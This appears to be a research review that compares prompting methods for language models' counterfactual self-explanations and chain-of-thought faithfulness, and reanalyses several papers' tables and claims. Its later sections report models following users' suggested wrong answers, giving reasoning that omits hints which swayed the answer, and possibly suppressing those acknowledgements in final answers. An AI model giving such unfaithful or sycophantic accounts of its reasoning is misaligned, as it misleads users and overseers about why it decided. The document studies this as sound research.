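The stages raise the score by 27 points with GPT-3.5 but by less than 2 with text-davinci-003, mainly because text-davinci-003 already changed 95% of the labels with a single prompt. Its improvement is about nine reviews in 500, which could easily be chance. In the preprint, the full pipeline scored 94.39 with this model, the worst of the three versions. The GPT-3.5 result is more reliable, since the full pipeline scored 85.6 in the preprint and a 27-point gap is about 136 reviews. Listing the words added 19 of the 27 points, and naming latent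 features first added the other 8.

Why GPT-3.5 did so badly with a single prompt is less obvious. On reviews, it changed more of the text with the single prompt than with the full pipeline (an average edit distance of 0.236, compared with 0.153) but flipped fewer labels, so the problem was not too much caution. The wording of the request may be to blame. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that most of the models did poorly when asked for a "counterfactual explanation", and that adding a definition helped. Even with the definition, the smaller Llama 2 model answered a single prompt about four adults eating on a tiled floor by remarking that they would have been more comfortable on carpet. If GPT-3.5 made similar mistakes with reviews, the stages may have helped mainly by replacing an unfamiliar request with a plain instruction to change some of the given words. A single prompt in plainer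 language would have tested this.

### News topics and sentence pairs

The preprint reports the same comparison for every model and dataset, and the stages do much less well outside film reviews. These are its label flip scores for the remaining combinations of the three OpenAI models:

| Language model | Dataset | Three steps | Words and edit | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | IMDB | 96.8 | 97.2 | 99.6 |
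| text-davinci-003 | AG News | 54.42 | 54.9 | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | AG News | 38.27 | 30.55 | 49 |
| GPT-4 | AG News | 86.8 | 82.39 | 84.39 |
| text-davinci-003 | SNLI | 42.19 | 39.6 | 40.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | SNLI | 34 | 32.47 | 56.39 |
| GPT-4 | SNLI | 69.6 | 73.6 | 78 |

Splitting the prompt into stages raised GPT-3.5's score by 27 points on reviews but lowered it by 11 on news and 22 on sentence pairs. Across the preprint's 15 combinations of model and dataset, including those with Llama 2 models, the single prompt scored highest in seven, the full pipeline in five and the version without latent features in three. The abstract's claim that the full pipeline did best in most cases is therefore wrong for label changes.

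The comparison is not quite even because the single prompt specifies the target label, while the pipeline's last prompt specifies only "a diverse outcome". This difference hardly matters for reviews, where a positive label can only become negative, but it may have lowered the pipeline's scores on the other two datasets.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the weak results on AG News to its four possible labels. That explanation is doubtful because a change to any other label counts as a success, so extra labels give an edit more ways to succeed. If an edit left the classifier guessing at random, its label would change half the time with two labels and three-quarters of the time with four. The GPT-3.5 pipeline also did worse on SNLI, which has three labels, than on AG News, and GPT-4 scored 86.8 on AG News with the same four labels.

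Better evidence comes from BAE, a program that masks words and fills the gaps with others, without prompting a language model for an explanation. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation for Text*, found that it changed 79.6% of labels on IMDB, 74.4% on SNLI and only 25% on AG News. So small edits are less likely to change the label of a news article, whichever method makes them. A likely reason is that an article's topic depends on many of its words, whereas a few adjectives can decide whether a review is positive. GPT-4's high score on AG News fits this explanation because it made larger edits there. Its edited articles had a similarity of only 0.64 to the originals, compared with 0.88 for its reviews. The number of labels could still matter if a model doesn't know which topic to aim for, but GPT-3.5 reached only 49% even when the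 prompt named the topic.

### The 2024 follow-up

The follow-up drops the latent features. The language model lists the words behind the label and then edits the text, and the researchers compared this method with a single prompt on seven models. The scores for four of them (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the two Llama 2 models) are identical to those in the 2023 preprint, so the new evidence comes from the other three.

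| Language model | Dataset | Labels changed, two steps | Labels changed, single prompt | Edit distance, two steps | Edit distance, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | IMDB | 93.56% | 99.57% | 0.389 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | AG News | 62.5% | 90.12% | 0.192 | 0.549 |
| GPT-4o | SNLI | 66.56% | 79.39% | 0.092 | 0.157 |
| GPT-4o-mini | IMDB | 98.58% | 100% | 0.413 | 0.642 |
| GPT-4o-mini | AG News | 66.33% | 66.6% | 0.173 | 0.485 |
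| GPT-4o-mini | SNLI | 47.09% | 51.4% | 0.185 | 0.282 |
| Llama 3 8B | IMDB | 90.95% | 97.34% | 0.453 | 0.522 |
| Llama 3 8B | AG News | 47.48% | 75.36% | 0.197 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3 8B | SNLI | 44.89% | 61.6% | 0.216 | 0.466 |

In all nine rows, the single prompt changed more labels than the two-step version but also rewrote more of the text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues see no clear winner, which is fair, because rewriting more of a text makes a new label more likely. On AG News, GPT-4o-mini changed almost exactly as many labels in two steps as in one while editing about a third as much text, so the stages clearly helped there. GPT-4o's results on that dataset are harder to judge, because the single prompt scored 28 points higher on label changes but rewrote nearly three times as much text.

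The two-step version did better on both counts in only four of the 21 combinations, all with GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. This suggests that the 2023 ablation found a large gain because it used weaker models. With newer models, the remaining benefit is that they change fewer words, which may be due to the instruction to change only the listed words. A single prompt that limits the number of changed words might achieve the same.

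### Whether the named features caused the label

The ablation shows that, with GPT-3.5 on film reviews, the stages help find an edit that changes a separate classifier's label. This result is meaningful because DistilBERT's prediction, not the language model's, determines whether the label has changed. However, it is not yet evidence that the latent features caused the original label.

The prompt for latent features contains only the task, the text and the label. Suppose one classifier labels a review negative because of the word "dull", and another because the review is short. The language model would receive the same prompt for both, so its answers could only reflect what usually makes a review negative. Such answers will often be right for DistilBERT, because it was trained on human labels, but they are least likely to be right when a classifier has learned something odd, which is when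 an explanation is most needed.

A successful edit also doesn't confirm that every feature the model listed mattered. If the model names "tone" and "pacing" and its edit changes the label, "pacing" may still have had no effect. Similarly, an explanation with a false claim about divorce could pass the closed-loop test.

In *FitCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) ran the two-step version with Llama 3 8B on AG News and found that 64.5% of the lists included words that did not appear in the article. The edits still changed the label 93.5% of the time, but Llama 3 8B also judged whether the label had changed, which probably inflated the figure. With DistilBERT as the judge, the same model scored 47.48% in the 2024 paper, though the edits in the two studies may also have differed in size.

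Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the model's own list with words that SHAP chose from the predictions of BERT, another text classifier. With Llama 3 8B on AG News, the share of edits that changed the label rose from 93.5% to 98%, and the edits became less than half as large. With Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, on short film-review sentences, the share fell from 92% to 86.5%. Using a list that was more likely to name the causes therefore did not always make the edits more successful. However, SHAP's words explained BERT's predictions rather than the language model's, and the language model again judged the labels.

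Bhattacharjee and colleagues could have tested the latent features with the material they already had. Their second prompt produces a separate list of words for each feature, so they could have changed the words for one feature at a time, such as "tone", and run each edited text through DistilBERT. They could also have given the language model features taken from a different review. If the edits had worked just as often with the wrong features, the gain from the feature step would have come from the extra prompting and not from the features.

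## Asking a model to name the decisive words before it changes them

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had language models list the words behind another program's label and then edit them. Two later studies, *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), test this approach on models' own labels. In both, a model labels a text and then edits it to try to change that label, either at once or after naming the decisive words. The model then labels the edited text, which determines whether the counterfactual is valid. The comparison of one prompt with two is unusually direct because the same model explains the same decisions and little else differs.

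### One film review, two ways of asking

Kalyvas and colleagues illustrate both methods with a one-line review that the model labels negative: "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience."

The plain prompt gives the label as negative and instructs the model to make minimal changes so that "the classifier" would predict positive. It defines a counterfactual explanation as a minimal edit to the words or phrases crucial for the classification. The model returned "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising."

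The words-first method uses two prompts. The first asks which words caused the negative label and tells the model to list only those. The model listed "dull", "predictable", "failed" and "engage". The second prompt repeats the definition and the request for a counterfactual, but lets the model change only a minimal set of the words it listed. This time the model wrote "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience."

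The model labelled both new versions positive. The words-first version replaces three words, while the plain version replaces or deletes seven.

Neither prompt mentions that the classifier is the model itself. Both describe the label as if any program could have produced it, so they give the model no particular reason to use any information it might have about its own behaviour. As with the latent features, it can answer with whatever usually makes a review negative. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl and colleagues (2025) similarly regard self-explanations that pick out parts of the input as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

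The basic test comes from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024). Its much plainer prompt asks the model to reverse the paragraph's sentiment with as few edits as possible, and does not use the term "counterfactual explanation". Since several models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study handled that term badly, it would have been useful to include the plainer wording as another single prompt.

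### Forty-two comparisons

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models on six datasets. DiscrimEval contains decisions about hypothetical people, and FolkTexts contains census data about individuals. Twitter Financial News tests sentiment in tweets about finance, and SST2 tests it in sentences from film reviews. MGNLI contains sentence pairs, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, which the model has to edit until its own numerical answer changes. Each cell below gives the percentage of the model's counterfactuals that were valid, first with the plain prompt and then with the prompt that asks for the decisive words before the edit.

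| Model | DiscrimEval | FolkTexts | Twitter Financial News | SST2 | GSM8K | MGNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 33 → 30 | 6 → 26 | 65 → 52 | 42 → 24 | 4 → 0.6 | 61 → 33 |
| Llama 70B | 90 → 47 | 67 → 69 | 88 → 93 | 94 → 83 | 13 → 10 | 87 → 91 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 → 84 | 68 → 58 | 82 → 86 | 84 → 95 | 6 → 2 | 58 → 86 |
| Mistral 24B | 84 → 60 | 53 → 37 | 82 → 72 | 98 → 83 | 0 → 74 | 84 → 72 |
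| Gemma 9B | 37 → 17 | 0 → 0 | 86 → 80 | 98 → 73 | 2 → 0 | 91 → 67 |
| Gemma 27B | 84 → 46 | 100 → 46 | 75 → 85 | 99 → 86 | 6 → 5 | 23 → 72 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 84 → 70 | 34 → 29 | 77 → 64 | 92 → 76 | 3 → 4 | 72 → 56 |

Validity fell in 30 of the 42 cells, rose in 11 and stayed the same in one. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, but the pattern is just as strong among the larger ones. Validity fell by 10 points or more in 21 cells and rose by that much in only six. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues call the effect "diverse" and give one example in each direction, which makes the results seem more evenly split than they are. In their examples, validity fell from 90% to 47% for Llama 70B on DiscrimEval and rose from 0% to 72% (74% in their table) for Mistral 24B on GSM8K.

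The Mistral result also looks suspicious. The researchers measured validity again with the earlier conversation still in view when the model judged its edited text. On GSM8K, the other six models scored higher with the conversation in view, whichever prompt they used. Mistral 24B did too with the plain prompt (0% without the conversation and 86% with it), but when it named the decisive words first, it scored 74% without the conversation and 1% with it. The table may have these last two figures swapped. If so, the largest gain in the study shrinks to one percentage point, but the count of 11 rises stays the same.

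Mistral 7B's validity on SST2 rose from 84% to 95%, but this counts only the texts for which it produced a counterfactual. It did so for 85% of texts with the plain prompt and 70% when asked to name the decisive words first. As a share of all texts, its valid counterfactuals fell from about 71% to 67%.

Gemma 27B's result on MGNLI is the best evidence for naming the decisive words first. Its validity rose from 23% to 72%, and the average edit distance of its valid edits fell from 40% of the text to 14%. Llama 70B's gains on MGNLI and the finance tweets are less impressive because it rewrote far more of the text. On MGNLI, its edit distance rose from 38% to 77%, while its validity rose by 4 points.

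### Why a restricted edit is harder

A list of permitted words makes no new edits available, so it can't help an editor that always finds a label-changing edit when one exists. It can help an imperfect editor by directing it to words that are likely to matter, but it does harm when it leaves out something important. If the model had listed only "dull" and "predictable", its best permitted edit might have described a film that was gripping and original "and failed to engage the audience", which a classifier could reasonably still call negative.

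The second prompt also asks for a minimal set of those words, and models are bad at judging how small an edit can be. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) studied this using tables of data, for which the researchers could work out in advance exactly which changes would alter a model's answer. When seven models were free to change as much as they liked, they almost always altered their own answer, but they usually changed far more than they needed to. When asked for the smallest change that would alter the answer, they tended to make edits that were too small to do so.

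Many of the losses in the 42 comparisons look like this second kind of failure. On DiscrimEval, Llama 70B's edit distance fell from 30% to 11% as its validity dropped by 43 points. On FolkTexts, Gemma 27B's edit distance fell from 14% to 7% as its validity dropped from 100% to 46%. Valid edits also became smaller in 17 of the 30 comparisons where validity fell.

The restriction does not explain every case. In ten of the 30 cells, validity fell even though the valid edits became larger, and four of these cells are on GSM8K. Listing the important words in a mathematics problem does not show how the quantities combine, which a model has to work out to turn an answer of 12 into 13. The distances also need some caution, because they cover only the valid counterfactuals, which can be different texts under the two prompts.

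### Ten models on reviews and sentence pairs

Kalyvas and colleagues used ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They chose film reviews and e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, because people had already marked the passages in both that justify the correct label. Each task has two possible labels. They added a third condition in which the model labels and edits the text within one conversation, so its original answer is still in the context when it starts editing. The table gives validity, which the researchers call faithfulness, as a percentage.

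| Model | Reviews, plain | Reviews, words first | Reviews, with history | e-SNLI, plain | e-SNLI, words first | e-SNLI, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 | 10.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3B | 43.7 | 46.2 | 47.7 | 20.7 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama 8B | 79.9 | 93.5 | 96.5 | 64.8 | 64.3 | 61.2 |
| Llama 70B | 82.4 | 89.4 | 96.0 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 46.0 |
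| Qwen 3B | 21.6 | 28.6 | 28.1 | 55.4 | 71.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8 | 80.9 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 85.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 83.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0 | 82.4 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 90.3 | 96.1 |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0 | 82.9 | 84.9 | 93.7 | 92.0 | 95.2 |

The paper's discussion and conclusion both state that naming words first makes the explanations less faithful. This is not generally true in comparison with the plain prompt. Naming words first did better in 11 of the 20 settings and worse in nine, and its average validity was slightly higher (62.9%, compared with 61.8%). It does look worse than keeping the history, since it did worse in 13 settings, better in six and the same in one. The abstract's claim that naming words "does not consistently improve faithfulness" is more accurate.

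The effect differed sharply between smaller and larger Qwen models, which the average doesn't show. On both tasks, naming words first raised the scores of the 3B and 7B models by 5 to 17 points and lowered those of the 14B, 32B and 72B models by up to 11 points. One would expect this if a list helps models that have trouble finding which words to change but hinders the others. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini fit the pattern too, since both changed more of a separate classifier's labels with a single prompt in the 2024 study. Llama 70B does not, since naming words first raised its score on reviews by 7 points and barely changed its score on e-SNLI.

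The larger Qwen models lost 7 to 11 points on reviews but less than 5 on e-SNLI, possibly because reviews are longer. In the appendix's e-SNLI example, the model has to edit "An animal is running outside" and lists three of its five words, "animal", "running" and "outside". The restriction therefore rules out very little, and both methods produce the same edit, "A cat is running outside". A full review can have hostile remarks in many places, and a short list will miss some of them.

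That example also reverses the direction of entailment. The printed question is whether "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" follows from "An animal is running outside", but only the reverse is true. If the models received this wording throughout, some may have answered a different question from the one the researchers intended. All three conditions share the fault, so it casts more doubt on the absolute e-SNLI scores than on the differences between prompts.

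In all nine settings where naming the words first lowered validity, the model also changed less of the text. In another five, validity rose but the model changed more. These 14 settings show the usual trade-off between changing the label and preserving the text, so they don't establish that either method is better. Naming the words first did better on both counts in the remaining six settings, while the plain prompt did so in none. The clearest example is Llama 8B on reviews, where validity rose from 79.9% to 93.5% and the share of text changed fell from 30% to 14%.

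The two studies partly disagree. Naming words usually lowered validity in the first and made little difference on average in the second. They used different models, tasks and prompts, and each tested one wording of the words-first method, so we can't tell why their results differ. Neither found an improvement consistent enough to justify adding the step by default.

### Edits in the places people would choose

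To judge whether a model edits the right part of a text, Kalyvas and colleagues compare its changes with the passages that people had marked. They call their measure Evidence-Supported Modification Precision, or ESMP. A program lines up the original and edited texts and finds the smallest set of replacements, deletions and insertions that turns one into the other. The score is:

ESMP = edits inside the marked passages ÷ all edits

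Suppose a person had marked "dull", "predictable" and "failed to engage" in the one-line review. The words-first version replaces "dull", "predictable" and "failed". All three edits are inside the marked passages, so it scores 100%. The plain version replaces or deletes those three words as well as "to", "engage", "the" and "audience". Five of its seven edits are inside the marked passages, so it scores 71%.

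Both versions removed every criticism and changed the label. The plain version scored lower only because it also removed "the audience", so its lower score is not evidence that it was less faithful to the model's reasons for the original label.

Naming the words first gave the highest ESMP in 15 of the 20 settings and the smallest edits in 15. Average ESMP rose from 40% with the plain prompt to 46%. But validity can fall sharply even when ESMP rises. When Qwen 32B named the words first on reviews, its ESMP rose from 43% to 60% and the share of text it changed fell from 26% to 10%, but its validity fell from 92% to 82%. Choosing a method only by its overlap with human judgement would, in this case, have meant choosing the one that failed more than twice as often.

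The prompt by itself can raise the overlap with human annotations. A model asked for words that explain a negative label will list words like "dull", because people give such words as reasons. If it may edit only the words on its list, it will mostly edit the words people would have edited. This would happen even if a particular director's name had determined the label. The annotators were explaining why a person would call the review negative, and they knew nothing about the model.

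For this reason, Herrewijnen and colleagues treat agreement with human explanations as a measure of plausibility. They also report that language models may still predict a sentiment after someone removes every word that expresses it. The model's decision then did not depend on those words, even if they would look sensible in an explanation. They add that people often explain the same decision differently, especially when it is a matter of interpretation, so low overlap with one set of markings doesn't prove an explanation wrong.

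Kalyvas and colleagues accept part of this argument. They conclude that the edits a model makes after naming the decisive words may reflect the structure of the prompt rather than what drives the model's decision. But they also take the rise in ESMP in larger models as evidence that those models are better at finding what drives their decisions. Validity also rises with size, which gives that claim some support. Still, a larger model may simply have learned more about which words people find important.

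Kalyvas and colleagues score the edits but do not test the lists. As with the latent features, they could have changed the listed words one at a time and compared the effect with that of changing words the model had left out.

Smaller edits may still make an explanation clearer, because a person comparing two versions of a long review will find three changed words more easily than thirty. But the words-first edit in the appendix is clumsy. It calls the film "engaging" and then says that it "managed to engage the audience". Neither study asked readers which version they understood better, and both papers acknowledge that their automatic measures don't answer this question.

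### Keeping the conversation in view

Keeping the history gave the highest validity in 12 of the 20 settings and tied for the highest in one more. It beat the plain prompt in 16 settings and raised average validity from 61.8% to 65.4%. Higher validity sometimes came with heavier editing. Qwen 7B gained 11 points on reviews but changed about half of the text, compared with 27% under the plain prompt. In seven settings, keeping the history improved validity while preserving more of the text.

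Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that having the original prediction in context helps a model write an edit that will change its next one. But the plain prompt already states the original label, so the label alone can't be the explanation. The conversation history also shows that the model itself gave that label, and it contains the exact question the model will have to answer again. Either could help. A prompt that included "you labelled this review negative" and quoted the question, without the conversation itself, would help to separate the two.

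No condition combined the history with a list of words. The plain prompt and the words-first method both leave out the original exchange, so including it might have prevented the larger Qwen models' losses with words first, or it might equally have made no difference. This fourth condition would have shown whether naming words adds anything once the prompt includes the model's own decision.

The final check has to leave out the conversation history. In Kalyvas and colleagues' description, the shared conversation covers only the first label and the edit. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' tests with the plain prompt, Gemma 27B gave the intended new answer to 6% of its edited mathematics problems without the history, and to 85% of the same problems when the earlier request was still in view. With the request in view, the model could take the intended answer from the conversation even if the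 edited problem didn't lead to it.

The effect can also go the other way. Llama 70B's validity on DiscrimEval was 90% when checked without the earlier conversation and 77% when checked with it. Mayne and colleagues consider the check without the conversation essential, because the original prediction can otherwise bias the new one. Testing a self-explanation inside its own conversation shows whether the model stays consistent with what it said earlier, which is much less informative than whether the edit would change its decision for another user.

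### Spending the second prompt on another attempt

The words-first method makes an extra request for every explanation, so a fair comparison would allow the single-prompt method a second attempt. If a plain prompt works 60% of the time and the two attempts are independent, at least one will work 84% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that fails on a text once will probably fail on it again, but the gain could still be large.

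Randl and colleagues take this approach. They found that counterfactual self-explanations often fail to change the model's prediction, so they generate several candidates at a high temperature, which makes the model's wording more varied. They run each candidate through the model and keep one that changes the prediction. They also provide a formula for estimating how many tries this will take. In their experiments, the method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

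Because this check already selects explanations for validity, validity can't also be used to grade the ones that pass, so their size and clarity would still need measuring. But for someone who only wants a counterfactual that works, checking several attempts looks like a better use of the extra computation than asking for a list of words. Kalyvas and colleagues turned off random sampling, so each prompt had one attempt at each text.

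### Model size mattered more than the prompt

Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that validity rises by about 12 points each time a model doubles in size, after allowing for the task, the model family and the prompt. On average, naming words raised validity by about 1 point, and keeping the history raised it by under 4. Averaged over the three prompts, Llama's validity rose from 4% at 1 billion parameters to 89% at 70 billion on reviews, and from 20% to 89% on e-SNLI.

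A gain of 12 points per doubling can't continue indefinitely, because validity is capped at 100%. The researchers also fitted a statistical model in which each doubling in size doubles the odds of success. Under that model, a validity of 50% would rise to 67%, but 90% would rise only to about 95%. The largest models may already be near the limit. With the plain prompt, going from Qwen 32B to 72B raised validity by 2 points on reviews and lowered it by 1 point on e-SNLI.

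The two studies agree about model size more than their texts suggest. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that the smaller version of each model tended to produce valid counterfactuals more often, but in their own plain-prompt results the larger version usually did better. Across three pairs of models and six datasets, the larger model did better in 12 of 18 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. Llama 70B beat Llama 8B on every dataset. Only the Mistral pair gives their claim any support, with the smaller model ahead on three datasets and the larger on two.

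Size is only a rough guide to ability, because a model trained for longer or on better data can outperform a larger one. DeepSeek R1 32B, the only model in the first study trained to reason at length before answering, had no clear advantage over models of similar size. Naming the decisive words first lowered its validity on five of the six datasets and raised it by 1 point on the other.

Neither study tested a frontier model of 2026. The largest model had 70 billion parameters in Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' study and 72 billion in Kalyvas and colleagues', and both came from 2024 model families. The losses among the larger Qwen models suggest that listing words first would help a stronger model little, but the Llama 70B result casts doubt on this. If a newer model changes its own label almost every time with a plain prompt, validity will no longer distinguish the methods on tasks as easy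 as these. Researchers would have to compare how much of the text each method changes, or use harder tasks like the mathematics problems, where nearly every model in the first study failed with either prompt.

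## Explaining an answer from reasoning written before it

In the self-explanations described so far, the model answered before the prompting stages began. Other methods have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, then use that reasoning as the explanation.

### Three ways of working towards an answer

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of producing this reasoning. One of their questions was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With step-by-step reasoning, also called chain of thought, the model reasons freely in one response and then picks yes or no. With sub-questions in one context, the model writes and answers sub-questions one at a time in a single response. With this second method, it wrote that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, and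 it answered yes.

When sub-questions are answered in separate contexts, the model receives each one in a fresh prompt without the original question. One example in the researchers' prompt asks for the maiden name of the wife of the basketball player with the all-time NBA scoring record. The model first lists three sub-questions: who holds the record, who that player's wife is, and what her maiden name is. The second and third contain blanks for earlier answers. Given only the first sub-question in a fresh prompt, the model answers LeBron James. It fills in the blank in the second and receives "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" in another fresh prompt. Once all the sub-questions are answered, the model sees them and their answers alongside the original question and chooses its final answer.

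The researchers used a fine-tuned model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, a 2023 Anthropic model. It answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four public datasets. Two of the datasets contain yes-or-no questions that usually require several facts, one covers elementary science, and one contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The prompts for all three methods included the same 14 example questions.

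### Truncation, inserted errors and misleading hints

To see whether the model relied on its reasoning, Radhakrishnan and colleagues first cut it off after each step and had the model answer from what was left. If the model already gives its final answer after the first step, the later steps probably contributed little. The truncation score is roughly the percentage of answers that differ from the final one, averaged over all the cutoff points.

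In a second test, the researchers used a separate prompt to have the model add a mistake to one reasoning step. The model then rewrote the remaining steps and answered the question, and the researchers counted how often its answer changed.

The third test is designed to detect causes that the reasoning leaves out. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer but says they are curious what the model thinks. In the other, the correct choice in every example in the prompt is A. The researchers checked samples of the reasoning and found no mention of either hint, so a loss of accuracy means that something outside the stated reasoning affected the answer.

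| Measure | Step by step | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a suggested wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Accuracy lost when every example's answer is A | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | none (2.1-point gain) |

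Separate contexts did best on every test of faithfulness and worst on accuracy. The model scored 79.7% with the example questions but no written reasoning, so separate contexts kept only about a third of the improvement from step-by-step reasoning. However, their accuracy fell less when a wrong answer was suggested. After subtracting that loss, accuracy is 72.6% for separate contexts, 64.7% for step-by-step reasoning and 56.5% for sub-questions in one context.

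Answering sub-questions in one context gave mixed results. Inserting an error changed the answer three times as often as with step-by-step reasoning, but truncating the reasoning changed it only about as often, and the model followed wrong suggestions more often. Radhakrishnan and colleagues place this method in the middle by averaging the normalised scores, which obscures that it did worst on wrong suggestions.

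Even separate contexts left plenty of room for improvement. The researchers estimate that over two-thirds of the corrupted texts contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer, but only a third of answers changed.

### Why separate contexts help

Suppose a user says that The Shins probably formed after Paramore. If the model writes every step in a single context, the suggestion is always part of its input, so it can adopt that answer early and write steps that support it. A separate prompt that asks only when The Shins formed contains neither the suggestion nor any mention of Paramore, so the model can't fit that step to an answer it has already guessed.

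The separation is incomplete because the model still has the whole question in its context when it chooses the sub-questions and when it picks the final answer. In another example, the question was when to watch out for vampires. The last sub-answer was "During a new moon", which was not among the choices, and the model chose dark places. No sub-answer mentioned dark places, so the explanation doesn't show why the model chose that answer.

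Differences in the final prompts could also account for part of the gain. The prompt for separate contexts includes a statement that the sub-answers are accurate and an instruction to "defer to them on all matters". The prompts for the other two methods contain only a request for the most likely answer given the text above. The instruction to defer could by itself make the model more sensitive to missing or altered steps and less likely to follow a user's suggestion. It can't explain the rise from 9.6% to 28.7% on inserted errors, because the prompt for sub-questions in one context didn't include it. But the large gains on truncation and suggested answers appeared only with the instruction. Adding the same wording to the step-by-step prompt would have shown how much the separate contexts contributed.

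Separate contexts can also improve a score for the wrong reason. In another experiment, users described their opinions before asking a related question. The model disagreed with them in 14.7% of answers with separate contexts and 4.7% with step-by-step reasoning. A rate of 50% would show no bias towards the user. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't count this as a gain in faithfulness, because they think the sub-questions failed to pass on enough information about the user.

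### The hint test on newer models

These results come from one 2023 model. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. None of the studies below repeats the three-way comparison on such a model, so it is unclear whether separate contexts would still help. Models have probably become better at writing the sub-questions. The 2023 model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, but *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, produced usable ones in most cases.

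Reasoning models sometimes mention a hint, so the hint test now measures how often they do. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Chen and colleagues, who established the six kinds of hint, had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

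The newer models may therefore be better, but rates from different studies are hard to compare. Young also found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart. An acknowledgement helps only if the user sees it. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgement of the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. Another possibility is that final answers usually summarize the reasoning and leave out most of it, including the hint.

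Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers may make a model's reasoning less faithful. *RFEval* (2026) compared versions of the same models before and after this training, and found that it lowered a measure of faithfulness in both model families tested. When the reward depends only on the answer, a model earns the same reward whether or not its written reasoning led to that answer.

### One short sequence for the answer and the explanation

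A complete record of a model's reasoning can be long and hard to follow. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) have the model write a separate explanation from its reasoning. The model first writes a short coded sequence of intermediate decisions, then produces the answer and the explanation in separate requests. Both requests contain the original input and the sequence, but neither contains the other's result, so the model can't tailor the explanation to an answer it has already given.

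The researchers designed a decision tree for a fictional lender and trained language models to imitate it. In one of their examples, a mortgage applicant aged 25 to 34 has an income of $83,000, a loan-to-value ratio of about 92% and a debt-to-income ratio below 20%. The sequence for this applicant is 1,0,0,0,1, and its explanation in words is as follows.

| Digit | Statement in the explanation |
|---|---|
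| 1 | The loan-to-value ratio is higher than 79% |
| 0 | The income is lower than $110,000 |
| 0 | The applicant is 34 or younger |
| 0 | The debt-to-income ratio is 40% or lower |
| 1 | The mortgage is issued |

The separate answer is "The mortgage is issued." The explanation is easy to read, but the applicant can't learn from it which check mattered most or what would have changed the decision.

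Cahlik and colleagues tested the method in three domains. The first is logistic regression, where the task is to multiply eight numbers by fixed weights and decide whether the total is above zero. The second is a randomly generated decision tree with seven levels, and the third is the mortgage tree. They trained five language models on 2,000 inputs per domain and tested them on 200. For three of the models, the table shows how often the explanation's conclusion matched the answer, first without the sequence and then with it.

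| Language model | Logistic regression | Random decision tree | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63% → 96.5% | 48% → 100% | 82.5% → 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.5% → 100% | 50.5% → 99.5% | 82% → 100% |
| Phi-4 | 47% → 99.5% | 50.5% → 100% | 83% → 100% |

The other two models also reached 100% on both kinds of tree. Without the sequence, agreement between answer and explanation on the random tree was no better than chance, which is about 50% because there are only two possible outcomes.

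The two texts can agree and both be wrong. On the random tree, the sequence raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B's answers from 47.5% to 74.5% but lowered the accuracy of its explanations from 98.5% to 74.5%, because the explanations now repeated the mistakes in the sequence. These less accurate explanations may be more faithful, since an explanation of a wrong answer should contain the mistake that led to it.

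The researchers also flipped digits at random in Llama 3 8B's sequences, and almost all the changes carried over to the explanations and answers. This is good evidence that the model copied from the sequence, but weaker evidence that every check in the explanation affected the answer. The last digit is the decision itself, so the model could have copied its answer from that digit alone. A better test would flip only the digit for income and have the model rewrite the digits after it to see whether the decision changed.

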